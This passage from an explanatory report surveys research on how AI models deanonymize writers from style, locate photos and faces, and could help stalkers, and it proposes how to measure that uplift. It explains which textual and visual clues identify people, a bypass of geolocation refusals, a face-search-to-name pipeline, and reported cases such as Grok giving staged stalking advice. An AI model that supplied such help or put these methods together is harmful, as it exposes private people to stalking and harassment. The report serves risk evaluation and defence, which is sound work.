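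Another test suggests that the models had learned more than names. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, given only the username and the forum, and then tried to name the author of each imitation. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the familiar accounts it had identified from real comments, 4% of the familiar accounts it had failed to identify, and none of the unfamiliar accounts it had failed to identify. Someone could use the same knowledge to impersonate these people, although the test did not measure whether the imitations would fool a human reader.

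More reasoning helped most with people the model knew slightly. Fable 5.2's accuracy stayed near 90% on very familiar accounts at every setting. On slightly familiar accounts it rose from 8% to 38%, and more than half of that rise came from the last step up in reasoning effort. There were only 19 slightly familiar accounts, so these percentages are rough. Still, the main Reddit test used the second-highest setting, so Fable 5.2 could probably score higher than the 31% it got there.

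### What gives a writer away

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Every Reddit comment in the test had at least 200 words, so greylag's complaint about a tram would probably have been too short to include.

Some reviewers identify themselves by citing their own papers. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 80% of the published reviews containing such a citation and 17% of the others. But only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained one, and they account for about a quarter of its correct answers. The ICML reviews also still contained self-citations, so part of the 55% may come from reviewers who recommended their own work.

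To find out how much a paper's topic helps a model identify who wrote it, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of text from 34 recent papers. When asked who worked on the problem, it named a coauthor for 12% of the papers from five keywords and for 53% from the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named a coauthor for 76%. In a similar test on published reviews, Opus 5.5 named only 2% of the reviewers from the title and abstract of the paper under review, but 28% from the review itself.

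The topic alone is clearly not enough to identify an author, but the comparison doesn't show how much style contributes, because the full text of a paper also adds methods, data, opinions and citations. The models' explanations combine style and content. For a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, Fable 5.2 cited "this particular pairing of syntax and subject matter". On the ICML reviews, its explanations for correct answers tended to mention technical reasoning and earlier research, while those for wrong answers more often described the standard form of a review. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

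The paraphrasing test comes closest to separating style from content. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to hide the author's style and keep the meaning. Opus 5.5 then tried to identify the authors again.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten (average) | Share of original accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
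| Published journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 81% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

Wording accounted for most of the accuracy on the volunteers' reviews but hardly any of the accuracy on papers. The rewriting may also have blurred some identifying details, so the drop in accuracy probably overstates the role of style. Paraphrasing gave the least protection to the people most at risk of being identified. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated very familiar, it identified 32 before rewriting and 27 or 28 afterward. The researchers did not run this test on the ICML reviews or with Fable 5.2.

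### An agent that measures style

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, combined traditional stylometry with web search. Their GPT-4.1 agent read a news article, gathered possible authors and samples of their work, and compared measurements such as vocabulary, sentence length and punctuation.

The search was the weak point. For 1,000 articles, the agent's list of 20 possible authors included the right one 1.2% of the time, and a list of 100 included it 21% of the time. The complete agent named no one correctly. An old model and a poor search method probably explain this failure, since GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and the later agents that searched for interviewees did much better.

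Zhang and Zhang then gave the agent a database of journalists and their earlier articles. The list of 20 candidates now included the author 78% of the time, and the agent ranked the right person first for 7.8% of articles and in the top three for 15.6%. The database supplies candidates by keyword and similarity of meaning, which mostly means by subject, so the style comparison has to choose among people who write about similar things. It helped, but not much. When the author was on the list, the style comparison ranked that person first 12.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a random choice from 20 names.

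The agent did better when the searcher already suspected one journalist. Half the articles in this test were by the suspect, and the agent had to identify them. With 500 earlier articles by that person, it scored 0.827 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Performance leveled off at around 300 articles. With ten suspects, the score fell to 0.363. Without the database of earlier articles, the best score for one suspect was 0.645, which is no evidence of skill, because an agent that attributed every article to the suspect would score 0.67 on the usual definition of F1. Few people other than journalists have signed 300 articles, and greylag's manager probably has fewer than a dozen long emails from her.

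Rewriting worked much better against this agent than against the models in the previous test. Simple paraphrasing cut its top-three success rate from 15.6% to 3.5%, and rewriting guided by the agent's list of identifying features cut it to 1.2%. But this agent depends on measurements that any rewriting changes, and the guided version was designed to defeat it. The results for Opus 5.5 better indicate how well paraphrasing works against current models.

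### Prompts with no name attached

People who use an anonymizing service to talk to a chatbot usually write much less than a reviewer or a journalist. To test whether an AI company could still recognize them, Pham and colleagues used 172,509 chatbot conversations from 25,357 users and 3,989 conversations between 146 programmers and coding agents. They treated the earliest three-quarters of each set as the company's records and the most recent quarter as anonymous.

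The best methods identified 50% to 75% of the programmers and up to 10% of the chatbot users, while falsely matching no more than 10% of unknown users. Random guessing identified at most 5% and 1%, respectively. One correct match was enough to identify someone, so people with many conversations had more chances to be identified. The programmers averaged 27 conversations each and the chatbot users seven. Older records worked less well, and adding more of them did not reliably help, because they also added more people to choose from.

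For the chatbot users, counting four-character sequences worked about as well as comparing conversations by meaning. These counts capture spelling and phrasing as well as subject, so the result doesn't show which of these identified people. The language a user wrote in may also have helped. The researchers dropped the few non-English coding conversations because the language alone would have identified the writer, but they describe no such step for the chatbot conversations.

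The company can also group anonymous conversations by author without knowing who anyone is. If one conversation in a group reveals a name, the rest lose their anonymity too. The researchers scored the groupings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every group contains all of one person's conversations and nobody else's. Their methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for simple baselines such as random groups.

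In early experiments, having a language model review the likely matches did not improve the results, probably because a 45-word prompt gives the model too little to reason about. A similar step roughly doubled recall in one test in the bulk-matching study by Lermen and colleagues.

### From a username to a person

A correct answer gives the author's real name for reviews, papers and most stories, but only a username for Reddit comments. The 31% and 69% are therefore rates of account linking, not deanonymization.

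Linking a text to a username can still harm the writer. Suppose greylag sends an unsigned letter about the night shifts to a local newspaper, and a model recognizes her from her forum posts. Her manager still doesn't know her name, but he now has three years of posts to work with instead of one letter. Lermen and colleagues describe deanonymization as two steps, building a profile of an anonymous person and then matching it to a known identity. The username makes the first step much easier, and an agent with web search can then attempt the second. Multiplying the 31% by the 67% of Hacker News users whom their agent named would not give a valid estimate of the combined success rate, because the two groups differ.

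Search could also make a model's guesses more accurate. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points with the ICML reviewer list, and similar lists, such as staff pages and conference programs, are often easy to find. An agent could also check each guess against public facts and drop the names that don't fit. Desai and colleagues expect that combining author recognition with web access will make anonymity harder to keep, but they did not test this. A first attempt at naming an author would be cheap, since Fable 5.2 cost about 20 cents per document in another of their experiments, which used a similar prompt to detect AI-written text.

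The two methods also expose different people. A model working from memory recognizes those who have written a lot under one name, while an agent with search can find someone who has hardly written anything if a public page describes her.

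## What can a photograph reveal about who and where someone is?

A photograph can reveal information its owner never wrote down. Suppose greylag posts a picture of herself at a tram stop after a night shift. A searcher could ask a model where she was standing, which is attribute inference because the answer is a place rather than a name. He could look for other pictures of the same face, one of which might have a name beside it. Or he could search the web using an object or some text in the picture, such as a hospital lanyard or a concert poster. Researchers have tested location inference far more than the other two tasks.

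### How models find a place

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash list the clues in each photo before guessing the location, then counted the clues behind its better answers. When the model came within 1 km, it usually cited signs (69% of cases), small street fixtures (66%), or the style of the buildings (56%) or roads (55%). When it got only the region right, it relied on the type of landscape (80%) and on plants and climate (75% each). In one example, the model recognized a shopping district in Austin, Texas, from its mix of shops and suggested which apartment building the photographer was standing in.

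Models sometimes cite clues that did not affect their answers, so covering a clue is a better test of whether a model relied on it than reading the model's explanation. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, gave OpenAI's o3 a photo of a church in Suzhou, China, and it named the exact building. After they covered the church's steel cross, o3 could name only the city. In photos with several good clues, covering one was often not enough to hide the location.

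Researchers usually measure the distance between the guess and the true location. They report the share of guesses within 1 km (roughly the right street), 25 km (the right city) and 200 km (the right region). The mean error can mislead because a few guesses on the wrong continent dominate it. On the photos that Shi and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 km but a mean error of 521 km.

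### Everyday photographs in California

Older tests relied heavily on landmarks and street scenes. Luo and colleagues wanted pictures like those people post of themselves, so they built DoxBench from 500 photographs they took with their own iPhones in six Californian cities. Some show a person in a public place, some show a home with nobody in view, and others show a person at home. The researchers posed for more than 100 of the photographs. In another 46, the location is visible mainly in a reflection, such as in a window or car door. These imitate a Japanese case in which a stalker found a singer's home after studying the reflection in her eyes in a selfie.

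The researchers gave the photos to 13 models without tools and to 268 people with less than six months' experience with this kind of puzzle. They counted an answer as precise if it was within 564 meters of the true location, the distance California's privacy law uses to define "precise geolocation".

| | Gave a usable answer | Median error of those answers | Within 564 m, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
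| Non-expert people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 81% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

GPT-4o appears to be the most accurate model by median error only because it answered so few questions. The last column counts missing answers as failures, and by that measure GPT-4o does no better than the people. The models' median errors also exclude statistical outliers, so the last column is safer to compare.

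The best models were about three times as likely as a non-expert to give a precise location. However, when *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) let 23 agents explore Google Street View, the best agent did worse than an expert. Many of the agents' failures came from never committing to an answer, so the gap may partly reflect caution.

Pictures of homes were harder for the models than pictures taken in public places. Averaged over the models, the share of precise answers was 11 percentage points lower for homes without people than for people in public, and another three points lower for people at home. For the reflections, the share was under 4%.

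### Newer models and other places

Most 2026 papers on this subject test ways of editing photos to protect people, but their results for unedited photos show what current models can do. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models. Gemini 3.8 Flash placed 24.3% of 4,536 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr within 1 km of their true location, and GPT-6.1 Sol placed 17.2%. On 5,000 street-level pictures from around the world, Gemini named the right country 66.4% of the time and GPT 57.9%.

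*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older models on street views from 88 countries and on the DoxBench photos of people at home. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often refuse to locate photos. The researchers bypassed these refusals for the home photos, so those results measure the models' ability, and an ordinary user would get fewer answers. But the refusals protected people less than they seemed to, because in more than 94% of them the model still described the clues to the location and withheld only the final answer.

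The table compares these results with those of Shi and colleagues, who used 525 ordinary outdoor photos from six world regions and excluded famous landmarks.

| Photographs | Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos, worldwide (Shi and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | 78.9% |
| Ordinary photos, worldwide (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | 66.9% |
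| People at home, California (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 19.1% | 59.3% | 89.3% |
| People at home, California (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 56.8% | 80.0% |
| Street views, 88 countries (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 5.1% | 20.2% | 45.5% |
| Street views, 88 countries (Wang and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.1% | 21.2% | 42.4% |

In these tests, the choice of photos affected accuracy more than the choice of model. GPT-5 found the right city about three times as often for Californian homes as for street views from around the world. (Judging by the percentages, the street-view sample was probably only 99 pictures, so those figures are rough.) *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that accuracy varied widely across four photo collections. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right city for 51.3% of the roughly 1,060 photos not dominated by a famous landmark, ranging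 from 31% to 82% by collection. GPT-5.4 got 39.5% right overall, and GeoSeer, a commercial tool built for this task, got 30.7%.

Landmarks also raise the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 73% of the photos with landmarks and 48% of those without. People who pose in front of a landmark are probably not hiding which city they are in, so the lower figure is the better guide to the risk.

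### Recognizing the photographer

Many of these photos have been online for years. Jiang and colleagues found that this had distorted earlier comparisons between general models and programs built to locate photos. In four of five popular test collections, between 56% and 98% of the test photos came from photographers whose other pictures were in the data that the specialized programs learn from or search. A program could match a test photo to another from the same trip without recognizing the place.

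To measure the effect, the researchers removed the shared photographers' pictures. The best specialized program then named the right country for 46.9% of the street-level pictures, down from 73.6%. Removing the same number of pictures at random made almost no difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from fourth place to first because its score did not depend on those data, assuming it had not trained on the same public photos. Outsiders can't check that assumption.

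The finding also matters for identifying who took a picture. Jiang and colleagues used a simple program that finds the most similar-looking photo in a collection of 4.1 million. For 2,644 of the Flickr photos, the collection held other pictures by the same photographer, and the program's top match was one of these 23% of the time. Most of the matches were probably pictures of the same spot, since nearly four-fifths of those the researchers examined were within 1 km of the original. Still, someone who posts views from the same window on two accounts, one that hides their identity and one that doesn't, could reveal the link through the photos alone. The researchers were studying flaws in benchmarks and did not test this scenario.

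### What tools add

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEO-Detective*, built an agent that adds tools to an existing model. The agent first rates how hard a photo will be to locate, based on visible landmarks, text, buildings and other features. It then chooses whether to ask the model directly, reuse instructions that suited similar photos, crop the picture to its most informative parts, or search the web for similar-looking pictures. If the answer is incomplete or poorly supported, it tries another method.

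The researchers tested the agent on 1,000 Flickr photos and reported results by difficulty. Combining the difficulty levels gives these overall figures:

| Model | Right country, model alone | Right country, agent | Right city, model alone | Right city, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 54% | 28% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 42% | 25% | 22% |

The agent helped o3 slightly and made GPT-4o worse. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of more than 11% at the country level, but the closest figure in the results is for GPT-4o using image search alone on difficult photos. On DoxBench, the agent did not raise the overall share of cities identified correctly for any of the four models tested.

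It did make o3 answer more often. On the 349 photos rated difficult, "unknown" answers fell from 46% to 23%, while correct countries rose from 36% to 40% and wrong countries from 19% to 37%. Zhang and colleagues describe the lower "unknown" rate as a greater privacy risk, but most of the additional answers named the wrong country.

Web search seems to help a model find a photo's exact location more than its general area. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini web search, the share of photos it placed within 1 km rose from 7.6% to 11.0%, but the share within 25 km fell slightly, from 39.2% to 37.5%. Having the model list clues first and then narrow the location step by step, still with search, raised these figures to 17.0% and 48.4%, a larger gain than search alone had produced. This method cost less than 20 cents a photo.

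Luo and colleagues found a larger gain from search, though in a smaller test. On 50 American street views, o3 located 17 precisely with search and 8 without, and search cut its median error from 6.4 km to 1.1 km. When they reran o3 with tools on about 30 DoxBench photos it had failed on, its average error fell from 169 km to 43 km. This second result probably exaggerates the benefit of tools, because a model that has failed on a photo will often do better on a second try even without them.

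As in the tests on text, an agent with search may also find the original post. Zhang and colleagues used photos from Flickr and don't describe preventing image search from finding the original Flickr pages, which could give the location. Image search could help less with a new photo that exists nowhere else online.

### From a city to a front door

Luo and colleagues express the value of an answer in bits, or halvings of the possibilities. In a simplified version of their formula, an answer with an error of *d* kilometers provides

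bits = log₂(148,000,000 / π*d*²)

where 148 million square kilometers is the land area of the Earth. An error of 25 km gives about 16 bits. Getting within 50 meters, close enough to pick out a house or two, takes about 34. By this measure, naming the right city is slightly less than half the work of finding a home.

In tests, models were much worse at identifying the street than the wider area. *GeoCloak* by Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), which is unrelated to Wu and colleagues' paper of the same title, tested older models on about 170 DoxBench photos. GPT-5 named the right state for 91%, the right city for 32% and the right street for 13%. The drop from state to city is partly due to scoring, because naming a neighboring suburb counts as an error even if it is only a few kilometers away. The drop from city to street matters more for safety. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had three guesses for each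 of the 500 photos, at least one guess was in the right neighborhood for 21.6% of them and on the right street for 8.4%.

Even a correct street is not necessarily a home address. Greylag may have taken the picture outside a friend's house, and the tests didn't require the model to tell the difference. But the tests also used only one photo at a time. Someone with three years of greylag's pictures could see which places recur, and a former husband who already knows her city would only need to find where she lives within it.

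### Recognizing a face and naming it

A general model can learn a face the same way it learns a writer's style, by seeing many labeled examples in training. Its developer determines, through training and instructions, whether it will name people it recognizes, so a refusal to name someone is not evidence that the model doesn't recognize them.

OpenAI added image understanding to GPT-4 in 2023. Before the company trained the model to decline requests to identify people, GPT-4 could identify mainly public figures, according to a *New York Times* report by Kashmir Hill. It recognized OpenAI's chief executive but not his employees. OpenAI's system card, a report on the model's risks and tests, covered photos of celebrities, members of Congress and the company's own employees. After the training, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and its measured accuracy fell to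 zero.

Anthropic's published instructions for Claude in 2024 told it to respond as if it were "completely face blind" and never to imply that it recognized anyone. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit facial recognition databases that include people without their consent. These rules apply only to the companies' own services, not to open-weight models.

The 2023 results are too old to show what today's models can recognize, and the geolocation papers did not test whether newer models would name the people in the pictures. If recognition still depends on how many labeled photos of a person a model was trained on, a private person like greylag is at little risk from a model working alone.

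### Face-search services

Face-search services can find people who aren't famous. They convert each face they find online into a string of numbers and look for the closest match to a new picture. Clearview AI sells such a service mainly to police forces, while PimEyes sells one to the public and returns links to web pages that show matching faces. In 2022 Hill tried PimEyes on a dozen *New York Times* journalists, with their consent, and it found photos of all of them, including some photos they had never seen.

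PimEyes returns web pages, so someone still has to read them to work out the name of the person pictured. In October 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that a language model could do this reading. They streamed video from Meta's camera glasses to a computer, where a program picked out faces and sent them to a face-search service. A language model read the resulting pages and extracted a name, and people-search sites then supplied details such as home addresses. The students said they built the system to raise awareness. They did not release it, and they published advice on how to opt out of the databases it used.

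The students connected components that already existed. The language model in their system never had to recognize a face, because it only read text that the face search had found. A rule against naming people from their faces would not have applied to that step. To prevent this use, a developer would have to recognize what the text was for, which is much harder than noticing a photo of a stranger.

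### From a picture to a name

Results on photographs are easier to verify than results on text. Phones record where a picture was taken, so researchers can check every answer, whereas many of the names that agents proposed for anonymous interviews remain unconfirmed. But the geolocation tests only involve identifying places, so they are closer to the study in which GPT-4 guessed Reddit users' cities and ages than to the studies in which agents named people.

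None of these geolocation studies measured the whole process of identifying a person by name from a picture. The Harvard students demonstrated that process, but they did not run a controlled test with a fixed set of people and a count of wrong names. Wrong names are a serious concern because a large enough collection of faces will contain strangers who look alike, and police in the United States have arrested several people after false matches.

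The risk to greylag depends heavily on what her picture shows. A photo of the tram stop would add little to what her complaints about the tram already reveal. A clear photo of her face could lead to a picture of her choir with the singers' names underneath, even if she had never posted about the choir.

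## How would one measure help with stalking?

Stalking is a pattern of behavior. The Violence Against Women Act, a US federal law, defines it as a course of conduct toward a particular person that would make a reasonable person fear for their own or others' safety, or suffer substantial emotional distress. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 also requires a "course of conduct". *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, notes that a single publication on a prominent website can meet this requirement. More typically, the stalker keeps watching, following or contacting someone who wants to be left alone.

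Stalking can involve working out who someone is, but many stalkers already know. Greylag's former husband knows her name, her face and her job. If she moves out and blocks him, he will want her new address, her shift pattern, her forum account, or a way to reach her. Tests of whether an agent can name anonymous writers hardly measure its ability to find these things.

Web search is also only one of a stalker's options. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 means that abusive partners use, including spyware, GPS trackers, shared phone plans and guessed passwords. Only one entry, reverse lookup directories, is devoted to looking people up. Even a perfect test of a web-searching agent would therefore miss many of the ways a chatbot could help a stalker.

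### Profiles of people whose names are known

Some of the earliest research on profiling named people was about phishing. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) describes how models can help an attacker gather personal details about a target and use them in a deceptive email. In *When LLMs Go Online* (2025), Kim, Song and colleagues studied the misuse of web-searching agents in cyberattacks involving personal data. One of their three scenarios was collecting that data, and they concluded that the safeguards in commercial models were limited. But a phisher needs only enough detail to make an email believable, such as an employer and a colleague's name, and those details wouldn't tell greylag's former husband where she lives.

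*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* (Lin, Pi and colleagues, February 2026) comes closer to measuring help with stalking. The researchers gave an agent only the names of ten consenting members of their own team. The agent searched public pages and wrote a report on each person's jobs, education, publications, collaborators and public contact details. A human analyst did the same task, and the subjects settled any disputed facts.

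| Method | Claims that were correct | Known facts found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 81% | 73% | 1.5 hours |
| Agent without the step that merges and checks records | 67% | 70% | 2 hours |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 4.2 hours |

The agent was faster but less reliable, and nearly one in five of its claims was wrong. The middle row shows that much of its accuracy came from reconciling its findings, for example by recognizing that two spellings referred to the same university.

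The comparison between agent and analyst is less clear. The analyst worked until the profile seemed complete, so nobody knows how much of it was ready after an hour and a half. The answer key also began with facts collected by hand, which probably favors the analyst. For a stalker, the hours spent working matter more than the total running time, and the agent required no human work until someone had to check its report.

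These results are still weak evidence about stalking. Lin and colleagues excluded leaked data, private accounts, and data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal records. Data brokers are an obvious place to look for a home address. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which compares AI-powered services for finding people, is also limited to public professional information.

### Testing chatbots with abusers' questions

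In October 2026 the technology site Digital Trends published Mehrotra's *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (2026), with a warning in the headline that the prompts could help stalkers spy on victims. The article is tagged ChatGPT, Claude, Ruth and Aimee (slightly misspelled). These are the chatbots that Prakash and colleagues tested, so their study is almost certainly the article's source.

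Ruth and Aimee are chatbots for victims of abuse, and the study was mainly about how well all four chatbots advise victims. The researchers collected 193 questions from academic papers and online forums. They judged that 54 of these, such as a request for spyware that works on a particular phone, might have come from would-be abusers. All four could assist perpetrators, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of such questions.

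That fraction is alarming for chatbots built for victims, but it seems to rest on very few answers. The researchers hand-graded only 49 answers each from Ruth, Aimee and Claude, and only six of the 49 questions were potentially abusive. Two-thirds would then mean four out of six, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. The general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, were also old. The researchers wrote their standard instructions with victims in mind, so the test doesn't show how the models would respond to someone who openly intended abuse. They also didn't ask any of the chatbots to find a person.

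### Reported cases

Journalists have come closer to testing that. McGlynn and colleagues describe an investigation of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. When the investigators asked how to stalk a former partner, Grok gave advice in stages and map links to public places where someone could wait for a named person. When they asked about a university athlete, it used game schedules and social media profiles to make its plan more specific. Refuge, a British charity for victims of domestic abuse, told the researchers that chatbots had also given harmful answers in its own tests.

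This account is good evidence that a chatbot with web access has given such help. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much the help adds, because it includes no success rate and no comparison with an ordinary search. A team's schedule is usually on its website, so Grok helps a person more if they would never have thought to combine the schedule with the athlete's posts.

The court cases mostly concern help other than finding information about a person. In one US case that McGlynn and colleagues describe, a court convicted a man of stalking after he used chatbots to impersonate a former friend and invite strangers to her home. Men parked outside her house. The man had supplied the personal details that the chatbots gave out, so a test of search ability would have missed this harm.

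In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint that the law firm Edelson PC filed in California in April, a woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote dozens of false psychological reports about her, and that he used the reports to humiliate and isolate her. She also alleges that OpenAI deactivated his account in August 2025 over content about weapons, restored it two days later, and took no action after she reported him in November.

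Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her claim that GPT-4o let him produce such documents "at a volume and speed that would not otherwise have been possible". Nobody has measured this claimed uplift. The complaint acknowledges that she has no direct access to his chat logs and relies partly on the documents he sent her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on May 6. The order was a temporary protective measure and did not decide whether her allegations were true.

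There is also evidence of people building agents specifically to find targets. Antipov (2026), in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* ("Doxxing at the push of a button, no experience needed"), reports that researchers at Open Measures found discussions of at least three AI doxxing tools on a forum whose members coordinate harassment. The tools connect existing language models to search services and databases of leaked records. The researchers also found finished dossiers on at least four private people.

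The developer of one tool said it could compile a full dossier from a single request. The report gives no accuracy figures, and forum members warned that the models mixed up different people. But these users have access to leaked data that the academic studies deliberately left out, so tests confined to public professional pages may understate what a determined harasser can find.

### Designing a test

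No published study appears to have measured how much a web-searching agent helps someone stalk a person. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 that dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. They also found no sign that xAI's published safety tests covered stalking. Some of the component tasks of stalking have partial measurements.

| What the stalker wants | Closest measurement |
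|---|---|
| Her job, education and publications | Lin and colleagues' agent found 73% of known facts about ten people |
| Her pseudonymous account | Lermen and colleagues' system found about 55% of 987 accounts at 90% precision |
| Her new home address | None |
| Her weekly routine | None |
| Where she is now | Tests of locating single photographs |
| News that she has moved or changed jobs | None |
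| A way to contact her after she blocks him | None |

The tasks range roughly from finding public facts to finding information that would let a stalker act. A test should score them separately, because an agent that does well on the first row may fail on the third, and an average score would not show the difference.

The searcher in the test should start with what a real stalker would know. Lin and colleagues supplied only a name, which fits a stalker who is a stranger to the target. A former partner could add an old address, the names of friends, a car, a hobby and a photograph. He could also quickly recognize a wrong match, so the agent's errors would hinder him less.

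The targets should be fictional people or consenting real ones. For fictional targets, evaluators would have to build a closed copy of part of the web and plant traces in it, such as a staff page, a choir program and a local news story. They could then stage a house move without endangering anyone, but the traces they chose to plant would determine how easy the target is to find. Consenting people have real traces, including entries on people-search sites, which sell addresses and phone numbers to the public. These participants would need the right to see and delete everything the agent collects. People who are hiding from someone should not take part, because even a well-protected test would create a new record of where they live.

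If one of those people-search sites sells greylag's address for a few dollars, an agent that finds the same address adds little to what her former husband could already do. Evaluators should therefore compare three groups of searchers with the same starting facts and time limit. The first would use only a search engine, the second would also use people-search sites, and the third would use both plus the agent. None of the profiling studies made this comparison.

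A single search also can't represent a course of conduct. Evaluators could run the agent every week for several months, change something about the target partway through, and record how long the agent takes to detect the change and how many false reports it gives. Automation might matter most for repeated searches. Checking for news of a former partner for 15 minutes a day takes 91 hours a year. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, a weekly automated search would cost $52 to $208 a year and take the user almost no time.

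Finally, people who support victims should judge how dangerous the results are. A long, accurate report on someone's publications may be harmless, while one line about when she leaves choir practice alone could get her killed. The judges should not know which tools produced a result. They should also count wrong addresses, because a stalker who trusts one may turn up at a stranger's home.

Work by Prakash and colleagues suggests that such judgments can be consistent. Two researchers who rated whether chatbot advice was safe for victims agreed well on a sample of 30 answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But survivors may notice different dangers than specialists do, so a panel should include both. When 114 survivors rated how easily they could act on the advice, they rated the answers that experts considered perfect no higher than the others, though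 there were only 22 of those perfect answers. In their comments, the survivors raised the fear of provoking the abuser 72 times.

### An illustration of uplift

Every number in this example is invented. Evaluators recruit 100 consenting people who have recently moved. Half of them appear on people-search sites and half have had their entries removed. Three searchers with different tools each get two hours to look for each person. A panel counts a search as successful if the result is correct and would let a stalker find the person at home or at a predictable time and place.

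| Tools | Successes, people listed (of 50) | Successes, people removed (of 50) | All (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Search engine and people-search sites | 33 | 8 | 41 |
| Both of these and an agent | 33 | 17 | 50 |

The uplift over the best tools already available is the difference between the last two rows:

uplift = 50% − 41% = 9 percentage points

People-search sites account for 23 points of the 32-point difference between the agent and the search engine alone. A study without the middle row would wrongly attribute all 32 points to the agent.

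The average of nine points also combines different results for the two groups. The agent adds nothing for people already on the sites, but it adds 18 points for people who tried to protect themselves by having their entries removed, which more than doubles their risk.

The sample is too small to be sure of the overall result. A rough 95% confidence interval for the nine-point difference runs from −5 to 23, so the agent might have added nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that large, the evaluators would need about 480 searches in each row, nearly five times as many. This is one reason a test on ten colleagues can't settle the question.

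### Legitimate searches

A high score on such a test would not mean that every use of the agent is harmful, because people with legitimate reasons could type the same request as a stalker. Greylag might ask it to find her own address so she can have the page taken down. A journalist may need to reach a witness, and a process server, who delivers court papers, may need to find the former husband to hand him a protective order.

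Advice has the same problem, because an explanation of how to detect a tracker also describes how people use one. Prakash and colleagues note that stalkerware and parental-control apps can do much the same things, and that the difference lies in consent, intent and power, which a chatbot often can't determine. McGlynn and colleagues suggest sending people to support services instead. But Refuge told them that chatbots were already referring people to its helpline without checking whether it was the right service, which left staff with more callers to redirect.

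Evaluators could use the same targets to measure how much the agent helps victims. They would run the agent on a target's behalf and count how many of the traces useful to a stalker it reports to her, and how many of those she manages to remove. They should also check the agent's advice. Prakash and colleagues graded 268 chatbot answers to victims' questions and found 86% inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe. The answers often failed to warn that changing a password or removing a tracker can alert the abuser and make him more dangerous.

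## Do models refuse to identify people?

A model can't check who is typing, so it can't tell greylag's former husband from someone with a legitimate reason to make the same request. If one such request in a hundred came from a stalker, a blanket refusal would block 99 legitimate searches for every harmful one.

A model also can't wait for a suspicious step before refusing, because there may not be one. To find greylag, an agent would summarize some forum posts, look up who works in hospital laboratories in one city, open a choir's web page and compare dates. Agents do the same things for genealogists and recruiters. Developers even reward part of this ability. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on a web-browsing agent, treats the agent's 94.3% accuracy on a test of factual questions about people as a good result. The harm comes from combining the steps and from what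 somebody does with the result. Researchers have found that whether a model refuses depends on how a task is presented.

### One pair of tables, three requests

Ko and colleagues built InferLink to measure this effect. It consists of pairs of ten-record tables, one identified and one anonymous, with one person in common. The tables in each pair share five columns. Three describe people broadly, such as the kinds of products they buy, and two contain rarer details, such as how often they ask for refunds. Each table also has four columns of its own. The two tables have no names, email addresses or ID numbers in common.

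The researchers kept the tables the same and changed only the request. In one case, the tables cover a shop's customers and a set of anonymous product reviews. In the harmless version, the user asks whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In another, the user asks whether any customer appears in both tables, to check that reviewers are real buyers. In the last, the user suspects a particular customer of posting anonymous reviews to boost ratings and asks for that person's anonymous record.

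Ko and colleagues made 60 pairs of tables and tried all three requests on each pair. An agent guessing at random would link the right records about 1% of the time, or 10% when the request named the target. The table shows how often each agent linked the right person.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
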